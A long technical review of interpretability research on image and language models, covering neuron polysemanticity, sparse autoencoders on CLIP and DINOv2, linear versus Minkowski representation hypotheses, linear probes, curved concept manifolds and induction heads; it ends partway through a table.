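In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, an older kind of image classifier that slides small filters across a picture. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) cites this neuron as a reason to look for a better unit of analysis than individual neurons.

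Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread this evidence. The neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to Newsroom America's account of the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata also reexamined an early published example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read the combination back out, but none do.

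The essay's retraining experiments test more directly whether features outnumber neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If the networks used superposition, the small ones would be expected to pack unrelated features together instead. This is good evidence against superposition in one family of convolutional networks, but it does not settle the question for ViTs, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

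*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a ViT, whose most strongly activating images have no evident connection. The method collects the patches that activate a neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, which is that unit's activation times its weight. It clusters patches with similar patterns of contributions and replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. The incoming weights are divided among the subunits so that the subunits always sum to the original neuron's value, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Each subunit responds to a more coherent set of images than the original neuron did, so different upstream units can evidently drive the same neuron for different kinds of picture. This is evidence of polysemanticity in DINOv2, but it does not show how many features the layer has.

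*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) found directions in image networks that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The same method gave largely similar results on recordings of the brain's visual responses.

Whether a neuron seems polysemantic also depends on what the observer knows. A comment on *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of someone who has never heard of entropy and finds a neuron that tracks it. The neuron responds more when a system is warmer, and also when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that it represents two unrelated features.

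### What SAEs find in CLIP and DINO

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the class tokens of a large CLIP image encoder and measured how coherent the SAE entries are. Each entry's monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the entry. They measured similarity with a separate encoder, DINOv2.

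At each of five places in the network, CLIP's own best coordinate scored 0.01, while the best SAE entries scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In 1,000 comparisons of two sets of images, the set that most people judged more focused also had the higher score 79 percent of the time, rising to 93.5 percent when the two scores were furthest apart.

Comparing only the best entries favors large dictionaries, which have more chances to contain an excellent one. But size was not the main cause of the improvement. One type of SAE still scored 0.57 to 0.73 with no more entries than CLIP had dimensions. Rewriting the activations sparsely makes the units more coherent even without adding units, so a coherent dictionary is not evidence that CLIP has more features than dimensions.

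Pach and colleagues also inserted an SAE into LLaVA, a vision-language model with CLIP as its image encoder. They could make LLaVA's text include a concept or leave it out by setting one SAE entry to a fixed value for every image token. This is level-three evidence that some entries affect behavior as their names suggest.

Joseph and colleagues measured how sparse such dictionaries are in their toolkit paper. They trained SAEs on every layer of a smaller CLIP model and of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, using dictionaries of 49,152 entries for vectors of 768 numbers. The CLIP SAEs used about 500 or more entries per patch, while SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 per token for reconstructions of comparable quality. When they allowed the SAEs to use only 64 or 128 entries, some entries were still polysemantic. An older SAE for the Kandinsky image encoder used 122,631 entries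 for a single class token, although it worked well for steering generated images.

Such numbers are hard to reconcile with superposition. If five hundred equally strong features were active in 768 dimensions, the interference with each one would be nearly as strong as the feature itself. The active features may differ greatly in strength, which would reduce the interference. Also, any 768 independent directions can perfectly reconstruct a vector of that length, whether or not the directions mean anything.

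Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations. Images may be denser in information than text. A patch also covers a larger share of its input than a word piece does, since CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens. The totals for a whole input are similar, at about 25,000 active entries for an image and 12,000 to 76,000 for a full-length text. The class token may need more entries than a patch because it summarizes the whole image. The training methods were developed for language and may suit images poorly.

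Their tables also show that the number of entries used depends on the accuracy the researchers demand. In layer 10, the patch SAE had a strong sparsity penalty, used only 89 entries and explained 72 percent of the variance. The patch SAEs for the other layers had weak penalties, used about 760 to 1,010 entries and explained 99 percent. For CLIP's class tokens, 64 entries were enough to explain 84 to 96 percent of the variance. The figure of 500 per patch therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices and isn't a count of the concepts in a patch.

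Surprisingly, replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect copy sometimes improved the model. The copy lowered the classification loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578 at CLIP's last layer, and from 1.8854 to 1.8694 at layer 7 of DINO. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE filters out noise. The gains are small, however, and the copies raised DINO's loss at seven of twelve layers, by up to 0.12. The CLIP figures are also hard to interpret, because the intact model's loss of 6.762 is barely better than the 6.908 (ln 1000) that comes from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. The calculation probably omitted the scaling that CLIP normally applies to its similarities, which would keep the loss close to that of guessing even when the model classifies well.

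Inserting SAEs does more damage to language models than to image models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. One possible reason is that choosing among 1,000 image classes requires only a little of the information in an activation vector, while predicting the next word requires much more. Even SAEs that reconstruct a robot policy's activations accurately can break its behavior.

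### Do the entries match concepts that people recognize?

If SAE entries were the network's true features, training a second SAE should return the same ones. Bağcı and colleagues rate ordinary SAEs as unstable by this test, though a variant called the archetypal SAE is more stable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the entries are understandable, which stability does not guarantee.

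The researchers adapted a test from language models, in which one model describes what activates an SAE entry and another uses the description to predict new activations. The test relies on text, so they used captions in place of the images. For each entry, they took the ten images that activated it most, cut each into a 4 × 4 grid, and had LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colors in every cell. Google's language model Gemma proposed a concept based on the captions and activation levels for five of the images. Gemma then used that concept and the captions for the other five images and five random ones to predict the activation in each of the 160 cells. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, Gemma described one entry as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions scored 0.76.

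Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, using three sets of photographs. Every dictionary had 12,288 entries, and they scored up to 200 of the most active entries in each.

| SAE type | Share of entries active | Reconstruction (R²) | Mean interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (penalty on total activation) | About 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps only the strongest entries) | About 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
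| Matching pursuit (adds entries one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

All the SAEs had an R² close to 1 (perfect reconstruction), but none had a mean interpretability score above 0.45, so good reconstruction does not guarantee understandable entries.

The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it may appear, because two of the three SAE types were not sparse. The encoders' vectors have 384 or 768 numbers, and the vanilla SAEs used about 6,000 entries to reconstruct each one. Superposition assumes that only a few features are active at once, so results from SAEs that use this many entries can't confirm or refute it. The matching pursuit SAEs used at most 100 entries, and they had the best interpretability score in six of the nine combinations of encoder and photographs.

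When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, a mean score of 0.35 fell to −0.01, so Gemma was using real information about the patches. In a second control, on photographs of birds, the final layer of DINOv2 scored 0.28 with its own coordinates and 0.35 with SAE entries, so the SAE passes at level two, but by a modest margin.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared seven measures of SAE quality. Only three pairs correlated strongly, and only one of those in the expected direction. Sparser SAEs tended to have more similar dictionary directions, whereas the linear representation hypothesis calls for sparse activations and nearly orthogonal directions together. Their measure of similarity uses only the closest pair of directions, though, so one near-duplicate among 75 million pairs is enough to raise it. (The next section looks at the geometry of DINOv2's dictionary in more detail.)

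The interpretability score did not track the monosemanticity score either, probably in part because of the formula for the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the sum of the weighted similarities by the number of image pairs rather than by the total weight. An entry that responds fully to 1 percent of images and not at all to the rest can then score no more than about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. Pach and colleagues print the same formula, but it could hardly have produced their scores near 1, so they presumably calculated the average differently.

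To check the interpretability score against human judgment, the researchers had people do the same task as Gemma for two matching pursuit entries, "branches" and "water". Sixteen participants gave usable answers. Over 14 images, their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma did better than the average participant on both entries. The study is too small to determine how closely human and Gemma scores agree. Because most participants easily found the concepts in both entries, it also cannot show whether the score is fair to entries that are harder to name.

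Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual information and that many of Gemma's descriptions were generic. Mistakes in captioning, describing or predicting can lower the score, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a problem with the SAE. The captioning prompt may also lower scores, because an entry for a whole object or for the arrangement of its parts will be hard to recognize from the colors and textures in separate cells.

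For comparison, an earlier study of SAEs on a language model found a mean score of about 0.15, so scores of 0.3 or 0.4 are not a sign of a failure specific to vision. These scores also don't show that image features are easier to understand, because the two studies used different explaining models and different data.

### The dispute over neurons in language models

The common view in 2023 was that single neurons in language models can't be interpreted and that SAEs are necessary. Comparisons like this one treat that view as settled. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

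Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

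A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few specialized "expert" MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or a single dominant one, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

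The answer depends largely on whether weak activations matter, and studies disagree about this. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence through roughly the highest 3 percent and the lowest 3 percent of their activations. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), had found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations often look very different from those behind the strongest.

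Larger models can use a smaller share of their neurons on each token but more neurons in total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, explaining one prediction therefore means covering more of them as models grow.

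In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still make one kind of contribution. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) adds level-three evidence, since steering with the vectors of selected neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

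Critics think the larger conclusion goes too far. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings. Researchers can describe a neuron clearly without understanding the computation it belongs to, so Hilton's objection could hold even if the 90 percent figure is right.

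The language and image studies use different definitions of a neuron. The language studies examine hidden units inside the MLP, after its nonlinear function. Pach and colleagues compared SAE entries with coordinates of the residual stream, and the raw baseline of Chiaburu and colleagues also consists of coordinates of a layer's output. A transformer reads and writes the residual stream through learned matrices, so there is little reason for features to line up with its coordinates. We therefore can't infer from the coordinates' low scores in CLIP and DINOv2 whether the MLP neurons of a ViT are as readable as Cammarata finds those of language models to be.

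## Are concepts in image models single directions?

SAEs, steering vectors and linear probes all treat a concept as a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from it in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a detailed study of DINOv2, but came to doubt it. They propose that the model represents concepts as landmarks, and that each token lies somewhere between a few of them.

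### Three conditions

Fel and colleagues state the hypothesis for an activation vector h with n numbers. It requires a dictionary of c directions $d_i$, each of length 1, and a strength $z_i$ for each direction, such that

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i d_i,\qquad c\gg n,\qquad \max_{i\neq j}|d_i\cdot d_j|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert z\rVert_0\le k\ll c$$

Here ε is a small number and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the strengths that are not zero.

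Overcompleteness ($c \gg n$) predicts that the model has many more concepts than dimensions. An SAE cannot easily test this, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size in advance. Near-orthogonality predicts that a researcher can read or change one concept with little interference from the others. Sparsity predicts that any one token needs only a few dictionary entries.

As Chiaburu and colleagues point out, a dictionary could meet all three conditions and still contain nothing that a person would recognize as a concept.

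### A dictionary of 32,000 entries

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on DINOv2-B, which represents each token with 768 numbers. Each image gives 261 tokens: 256 patches, a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 entries, of which it uses eight per token. To make the results stable between training runs, the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. They approximated the range of real activations with 128,000 cluster centers from 1.4 million images. The SAE explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

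Much of this fits the hypothesis. Eight entries per token is very sparse, although the unexplained variance, up to 12 percent, may contain further structure. Each entry is spread over many coordinates rather than aligned with a single one. Most entries respond to specific content and can be active anywhere in an image. Several hundred are active only on the registers and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

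Other findings fit the idea that concepts are single directions less well. Fel and colleagues compared the dot products between entries in a trained dictionary with those in two reference dictionaries of the same size. One reference contained random directions, and the other contained 32,000 directions that a computer had spread as evenly as it could, with no pair's dot product above 0.066 in magnitude. The trained dictionary had more strongly aligned pairs than either reference, and its entries were concentrated in fewer dimensions.

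The comparison is not quite fair. Both references cover all directions evenly, while the SAE's entries had to be averages of real activations, which vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Fel and colleagues mention this uneven variance as a possible explanation. A dictionary of randomly chosen real activations would have been a more informative baseline.

Some pairs of entries, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Their dot products are close to −1, which violates the near-orthogonality condition as written because it requires values near 0. But this SAE doesn't allow negative strengths, so it needs two entries to represent the two ends of one axis. Opposite pairs are therefore weak evidence against linear directions.

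Three entries are weakly active throughout the dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The hypothesis allows for a few entries that are always active, but every patch has a position, so position is not a concept that only some patches contain.

Different tasks use different parts of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues ranked the entries by how much each contributed to linear probes for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation. The 50 most important entries for segmentation all marked contours. Those for depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. For each task, the top 100 entries were more aligned with one another than random entries were, and they spanned fewer dimensions. Some of this alignment comes from the selection itself, because entries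 that align with the same probe also tend to align with one another. How often two entries were active together correlated with their alignment at only 0.28, so being active together explains little of the dictionary's geometry.

### Concepts that are active elsewhere

For several ImageNet classes, one of the three entries that contribute most to the classification is active across much of the image but not on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, the entry's heatmap is bright around the rabbit and dark on it. The model may therefore recognize rabbits by their surroundings.

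Fel and colleagues checked this by running the model 8,000 times per explanation, with random parts of the picture hidden, to find which parts had to be visible for the entry to be active. The rabbit mattered most. When they removed it, the entry was no longer active in the background. They call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of logical condition, that the object is somewhere in the image but not in this patch.

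Attention makes this possible by carrying information about the object into the background patches. Vilas and colleagues saw a similar effect when they decoded the object's class from background patches. This information also helps a classifier that takes the average of DINOv2's patch tokens as input, because evidence in the background still counts when something covers part of the object. The interpretation as negation is less certain, because an entry that meant "background of a rabbit photograph" would produce the same heatmap and the same result in the masking test.

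Misleading heatmaps also occur in CLIP. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature for "despair" that was most active on a bare patch of floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the image had caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. About 14 percent of those at layer 22 were active somewhere other than their cause, but such features were rare in the first eight layers. They also pasted patches into a blank image one by one, and the activation returned faster with patches chosen by tracing it back to its causes than with the patches where the feature had been most active.

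*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a related failure in an ordinary ViT classifier. Its method links concepts to words and maps where each concept appears in an image. The maps highlight the named part in convolutional networks, but in the ViT the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile.

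A heatmap shows only where an entry is active, so finding what activates it requires a separate test, such as hiding parts of the image.

### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative based on how attention works. Each attention head mixes the tokens' contents, called value vectors, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The mixture therefore always lies within the region the value vectors enclose, called their convex hull. With three value vectors, the hull is a triangle. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results.

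Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, so the researchers call their proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It states that the dictionary divides into groups of landmarks, or archetypes, and that a token x combines a few of these groups:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in T_i} w_{ij}\,a_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\in T_i} w_{ij}=1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active groups, $T_i$ is the list of landmarks in group $i$, and $a_j$ is one landmark. One group might contain kinds of animal, another colors, and a third positions.

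Suppose one head mixes the landmarks rabbit (4, 0, 0) and cat (0, 4, 0), and another mixes brown (0, 0, 2) and white (0, 0, −2). If a token has weights of 0.75 on rabbit and brown and 0.25 on cat and white, the heads contribute (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to (3, 1, 1). A full rabbit of the same color would be at (4, 0, 1). The table compares two ways of making the token more rabbit-like: adding multiples of the rabbit direction (1, 0, 0), and moving toward the full rabbit.

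| Change | Token | Implied weights (rabbit, cat) | Distance from full rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Add the rabbit direction once | (4, 1, 1) | 1, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Add it three times | (6, 1, 1) | 1.5, 0.25 | 2.24 |
| Move halfway to the full rabbit | (3.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.71 |
| Move all the way | (4, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0 |

Under the linear hypothesis, (6, 1, 1) is a token with a very strong rabbit feature. No attention weights could produce that token under the Minkowski hypothesis, so it represents nothing, and steering should move a token toward a landmark but not past it.

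Fel and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis could explain why steering with SAE entries stops helping, or backfires, beyond a certain strength, though they do not present this as an experimental result. A plateau in the effect of steering would not confirm the hypothesis, because transformer layers rescale each vector before using it. Once one direction dominates a vector, adding more of it hardly changes the rescaled vector, whether or not there is a landmark.

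### How far the evidence separates the two accounts

The linear and Minkowski hypotheses both describe a token as a sum of a few parts. Each part is a direction multiplied by a strength under the linear hypothesis, and a point in a bounded region under the Minkowski hypothesis. Fel and colleagues present three observations that favor bounded regions, but they call these observations "compatible evidence, not proof".

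The first test compared two kinds of path between pairs of tokens. Straight lines quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths that stepped between neighboring tokens stayed close to it. However, the second kind of path passes through real tokens, so it stays close almost by construction. Straight lines could also leave the region if the linear hypothesis were true, because the point halfway between a rabbit token and a car token would have both features at half strength, which real images may rarely produce.

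The second observation is that mixtures of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the image's tokens more accurately than the SAE did, even though the landmarks must be averages of that image's own tokens. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that preserves the most variance, would do at least as well with nine dimensions and no landmarks. The result is therefore good evidence that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions, but not that they fill a region with corners. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because its dictionary has to work for every image.

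Third, the landmarks fell into groups that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. Ordinary correlated features would form groups too.

The argument from attention is mathematically sound, but it covers only what the attention heads add at one layer, not the MLPs or what earlier layers have already put in the residual stream. It also applies equally to language models, which use the same kind of attention, so it gives no reason to expect images to be different. DINOv2's training may be a reason, because it compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, which could encourage the model to organize tokens around landmarks. Fel and colleagues prove that, even if the hypothesis is true, a single layer's activations generally do not determine which regions were added together. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to identify them.

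Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that a model needs linear representations to generalize to new combinations of concepts. For example, CLIP's training images include many cats on people but few people on cats, yet the description "a photo of a person" should work for both. Uselis and colleagues assume that linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts recognize every combination, and that their probabilities don't depend on which combinations they trained on. They prove that, under standard training and for concepts with two values each, every image vector must then be a sum of one part per concept, and the change in the vector when one concept changes must be at right angles to the change when another does.

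CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models showed this structure only partially, and those with more of it handled unseen combinations better. The theorem covers how concepts combine, but not how the values of a single concept are arranged. For example, the vectors for colors could form a ring and still add to the vectors for object shapes at right angles. The result therefore mainly supports what the two accounts have in common.

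Landmarks and directions can also be hard to tell apart. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) reports that comparing an ImageNet photograph's DINOv3 vector with the average vector of each class identified the correct class 85.5 percent of the time. The errors came from variation within each class, which tended to run along the directions of a few similar classes' averages. Randomly rotating this variation without changing its size raised accuracy to 100 percent. The same structure appeared in language and audio models. The result fits both accounts, because a class average looks like a landmark but the classifier uses it as a direction by taking a dot product with it.

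Interventions could separate the accounts better. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed patch vectors in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 along the direction $d_k$ of a single SAE entry:

$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k d_k$$

Values of γ above 1 strengthen the entry, values below 1 weaken it, and γ = 1 leaves it unchanged. A decoder then turned the edited patches back into a picture, so people could see, for example, whether an entry represented the presence of a pattern or its density.

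Gu and colleagues tested whether these edited pictures help by having GPT-5.6-Terra judge which of two new photographs activated an entry more. Guessing would be right half the time. The judge saw images that strongly activated the entry, either alone or with the edited pictures. Adding the edited pictures raised accuracy from 66.3 to 68.2 percent on DINOv3 entries for bird photographs, but lowered it from 74.7 to 71.4 percent on DINOv3 entries for ImageNet.

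Single directions can have visible effects, but these effects explain only a little more than example images do. The benchmark left out entries that were active on more than 0.1 percent of images or had more than 20 percent of their activation in the background. Those rules would exclude the permanent position entries and the Elsewhere concepts, which are the hardest to explain as single directions. To support the landmark account, a study would have to show that an effect peaks at a particular point and weakens beyond it.

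### What a linear probe proves

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful linear probe is weaker evidence that a model has a direction for a variable than researchers often assume. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth variable. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a probe could read both almost perfectly from a random, untrained network about 100 units wide.

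The researchers therefore also run the prediction in reverse, from the variables to the activations. If f is the activation vector, $\bar f$ its average and $\hat f(y)$ the best linear prediction of f from the variables y, then

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\hat f(y)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}$$

This is the share of the model's variance that the variables account for. It is close to 1 if the variables are the main axes of the representation, and low if they are only a small part of it.

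Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions take 12 numbers to describe. Probes on the class token predicted the positions with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the class token. In an untrained copy of the model, a well-tuned probe predicted the positions with an R² of 0.66, and the positions explained 2% of the variance. Training therefore adds much more position-related structure than the probe scores alone suggest.

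A reverse score of 0.18 is also not as low as it looks, because in one of the two drawing styles no 12 directions could have accounted for more than 61 percent of the variance. The positions reached about a third of that maximum. On photographs of celebrities, annotated features reached 28 to 36 percent of their maximum in pretrained models and 7 to 11 percent in untrained ones. The largest DINOv3 model had higher forward scores than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but lower reverse scores (0.169 against 0.257). Larger models apparently represent positions more precisely but with a smaller share of their variance.

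The researchers also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. The directions for position evidently carry over between styles to some extent, which is better evidence that they track position itself than a high score within one style would be.

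A low reverse score does not refute the linear representation hypothesis. If a model had 100 independent features of equal variance, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, a probe could read any one of them perfectly, yet that feature would account for only 1 percent of the variance. Under the hypothesis, a model has thousands of features, so reverse scores should be low for almost any short list of variables. Kutluozen and colleagues test a stronger claim, that a chosen set of variables dominates the representation, and they acknowledge that their measures underrate features that are sparse or curved.

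A good probe score proves only that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the variable on data like the probe's training data. Any stronger claim requires at least a comparison with a probe trained on an untrained copy of the model.

### Curved concepts in language models

Language models also store some concepts in shapes more complicated than a straight line. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

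Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such shapes affect what the model does. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and replaced its activations with points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the loop, the model's answer moved through the days in order. A straight path across the loop instead made the probability jump between days that are not adjacent, and at times made words that are not days more likely than any single day. The results were similar for months, letters and ages, and for the position of a simulated car in a video world model.

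*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose predictions over numbers form a bell curve. Steering in a straight line moved the bell curve's center but also made the bell curve too wide, while steering along the curved set of activations preserved its shape. In simulations with curved surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight-line steering failed badly only when the surface was sharply curved, and that stronger steering made the failure worse. A single direction can therefore approximate small changes well even when the concept as a whole is curved.

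A smooth shape of this kind is called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

They distinguish three ways an SAE might represent the loop of weekdays. It could capture the loop with a few entries that together span its plane and are all active for every day, in different proportions. It could shatter the loop into separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Or it could dilute the loop across many overlapping entries, with no small group accounting for all of it.

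Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For calendar years, many entries responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

This may explain some known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve differently, so their entries disagree even if both are valid. Steering with one entry can push an activation off the curve, and a label for one entry describes only a fragment of it. Looking for entries with similar directions did not reassemble the fragments. Grouping entries by which ones are active together and which exclude each other worked better.

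Their experiments used artificial data and a language model, but DINOv2's position entries may be similar fragments. Fel and colleagues found that, by the final layers, DINOv2 represents a patch's position on a roughly two-dimensional sheet. An SAE whose strengths can't be negative needs separate entries for left and right, even though both describe horizontal position.

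## Do image and video models have induction heads?

In an induction circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. This is the best-understood example of how attention heads in language models use the content of the model's vectors. Small transformers form the same circuit when their inputs are continuous vectors instead of words. For large image, video and robot models, the evidence so far is about related abilities and attention patterns, not the circuit itself.

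### How the two heads work together

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again. To predict "Quill", the model has to attend from the second "Ada" to the earlier "Quill". At first, each token's vector represents only its own word, so nothing in the vector for "Quill" links it to "Ada". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit therefore needs two attention layers. One layer adds information about "Ada" to the vector for "Quill", and a later layer uses that information to find "Quill".

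The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, finds the preceding token by position, whatever the words are. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), when "Quill" follows "Ada", the head adds $W_O W_V w_A$ to the vector for "Quill", where $w_A$ is the vector for "Ada" and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Multiplying by these matrices changes the vector, so later layers can distinguish a token that follows "Ada" from "Ada" itself.

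The induction head, in the later layer, selects tokens by their content. At the second "Ada", it attends to "Quill", the token that carries this changed vector, and copies "Quill" as a prediction for the next token.

### The repeated-sequence test

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that token (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't complete the sequence from phrases it memorized in training.

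For a sequence of K tokens followed by the same K tokens, the prefix-matching score is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_{K+t\,\to\,t+1}$$

where $a_{i\to j}$ is the attention weight from the token at position i to the token at position j. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens and average over 1,000 sequences. A sequence of four is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the model receives "lamp seven green rope lamp seven green rope", and one of its heads has the invented weights in the fourth column.

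| Position | Token | Correct target | Weight on target | Weight if attention is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | seven (position 2) | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 6 | seven | green (position 3) | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 7 | green | rope (position 4) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 8 | rope | lamp (position 5) | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The head scores 0.8, against 0.16 for a head that spreads its attention evenly. With 50 tokens, even attention would score only about 0.014.

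The score does not measure copying, which must be checked separately by examining the head's output. Successful copying also does not prove that a model has induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models of 1.7 billion parameters with versions that have an added component for copying. On repeated random sequences of length 128, the modified models had 4 heads with a score above 0.3, while the ordinary ones had 13 to 15. The modified models still copied better, because the added component did much of the copying.

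### What the circuit needs from its input

Induction heads in language models rely on order, repetition and a training task that rewards predicting what comes next. Other kinds of model meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Model | Order | Repetition | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT image encoder | A grid, with attention in all directions | Almost never exact | Usually none about what comes next |
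| Image generator that outputs codes one at a time | Yes, often row by row | Exact, because the codes come from a fixed list | The next code |
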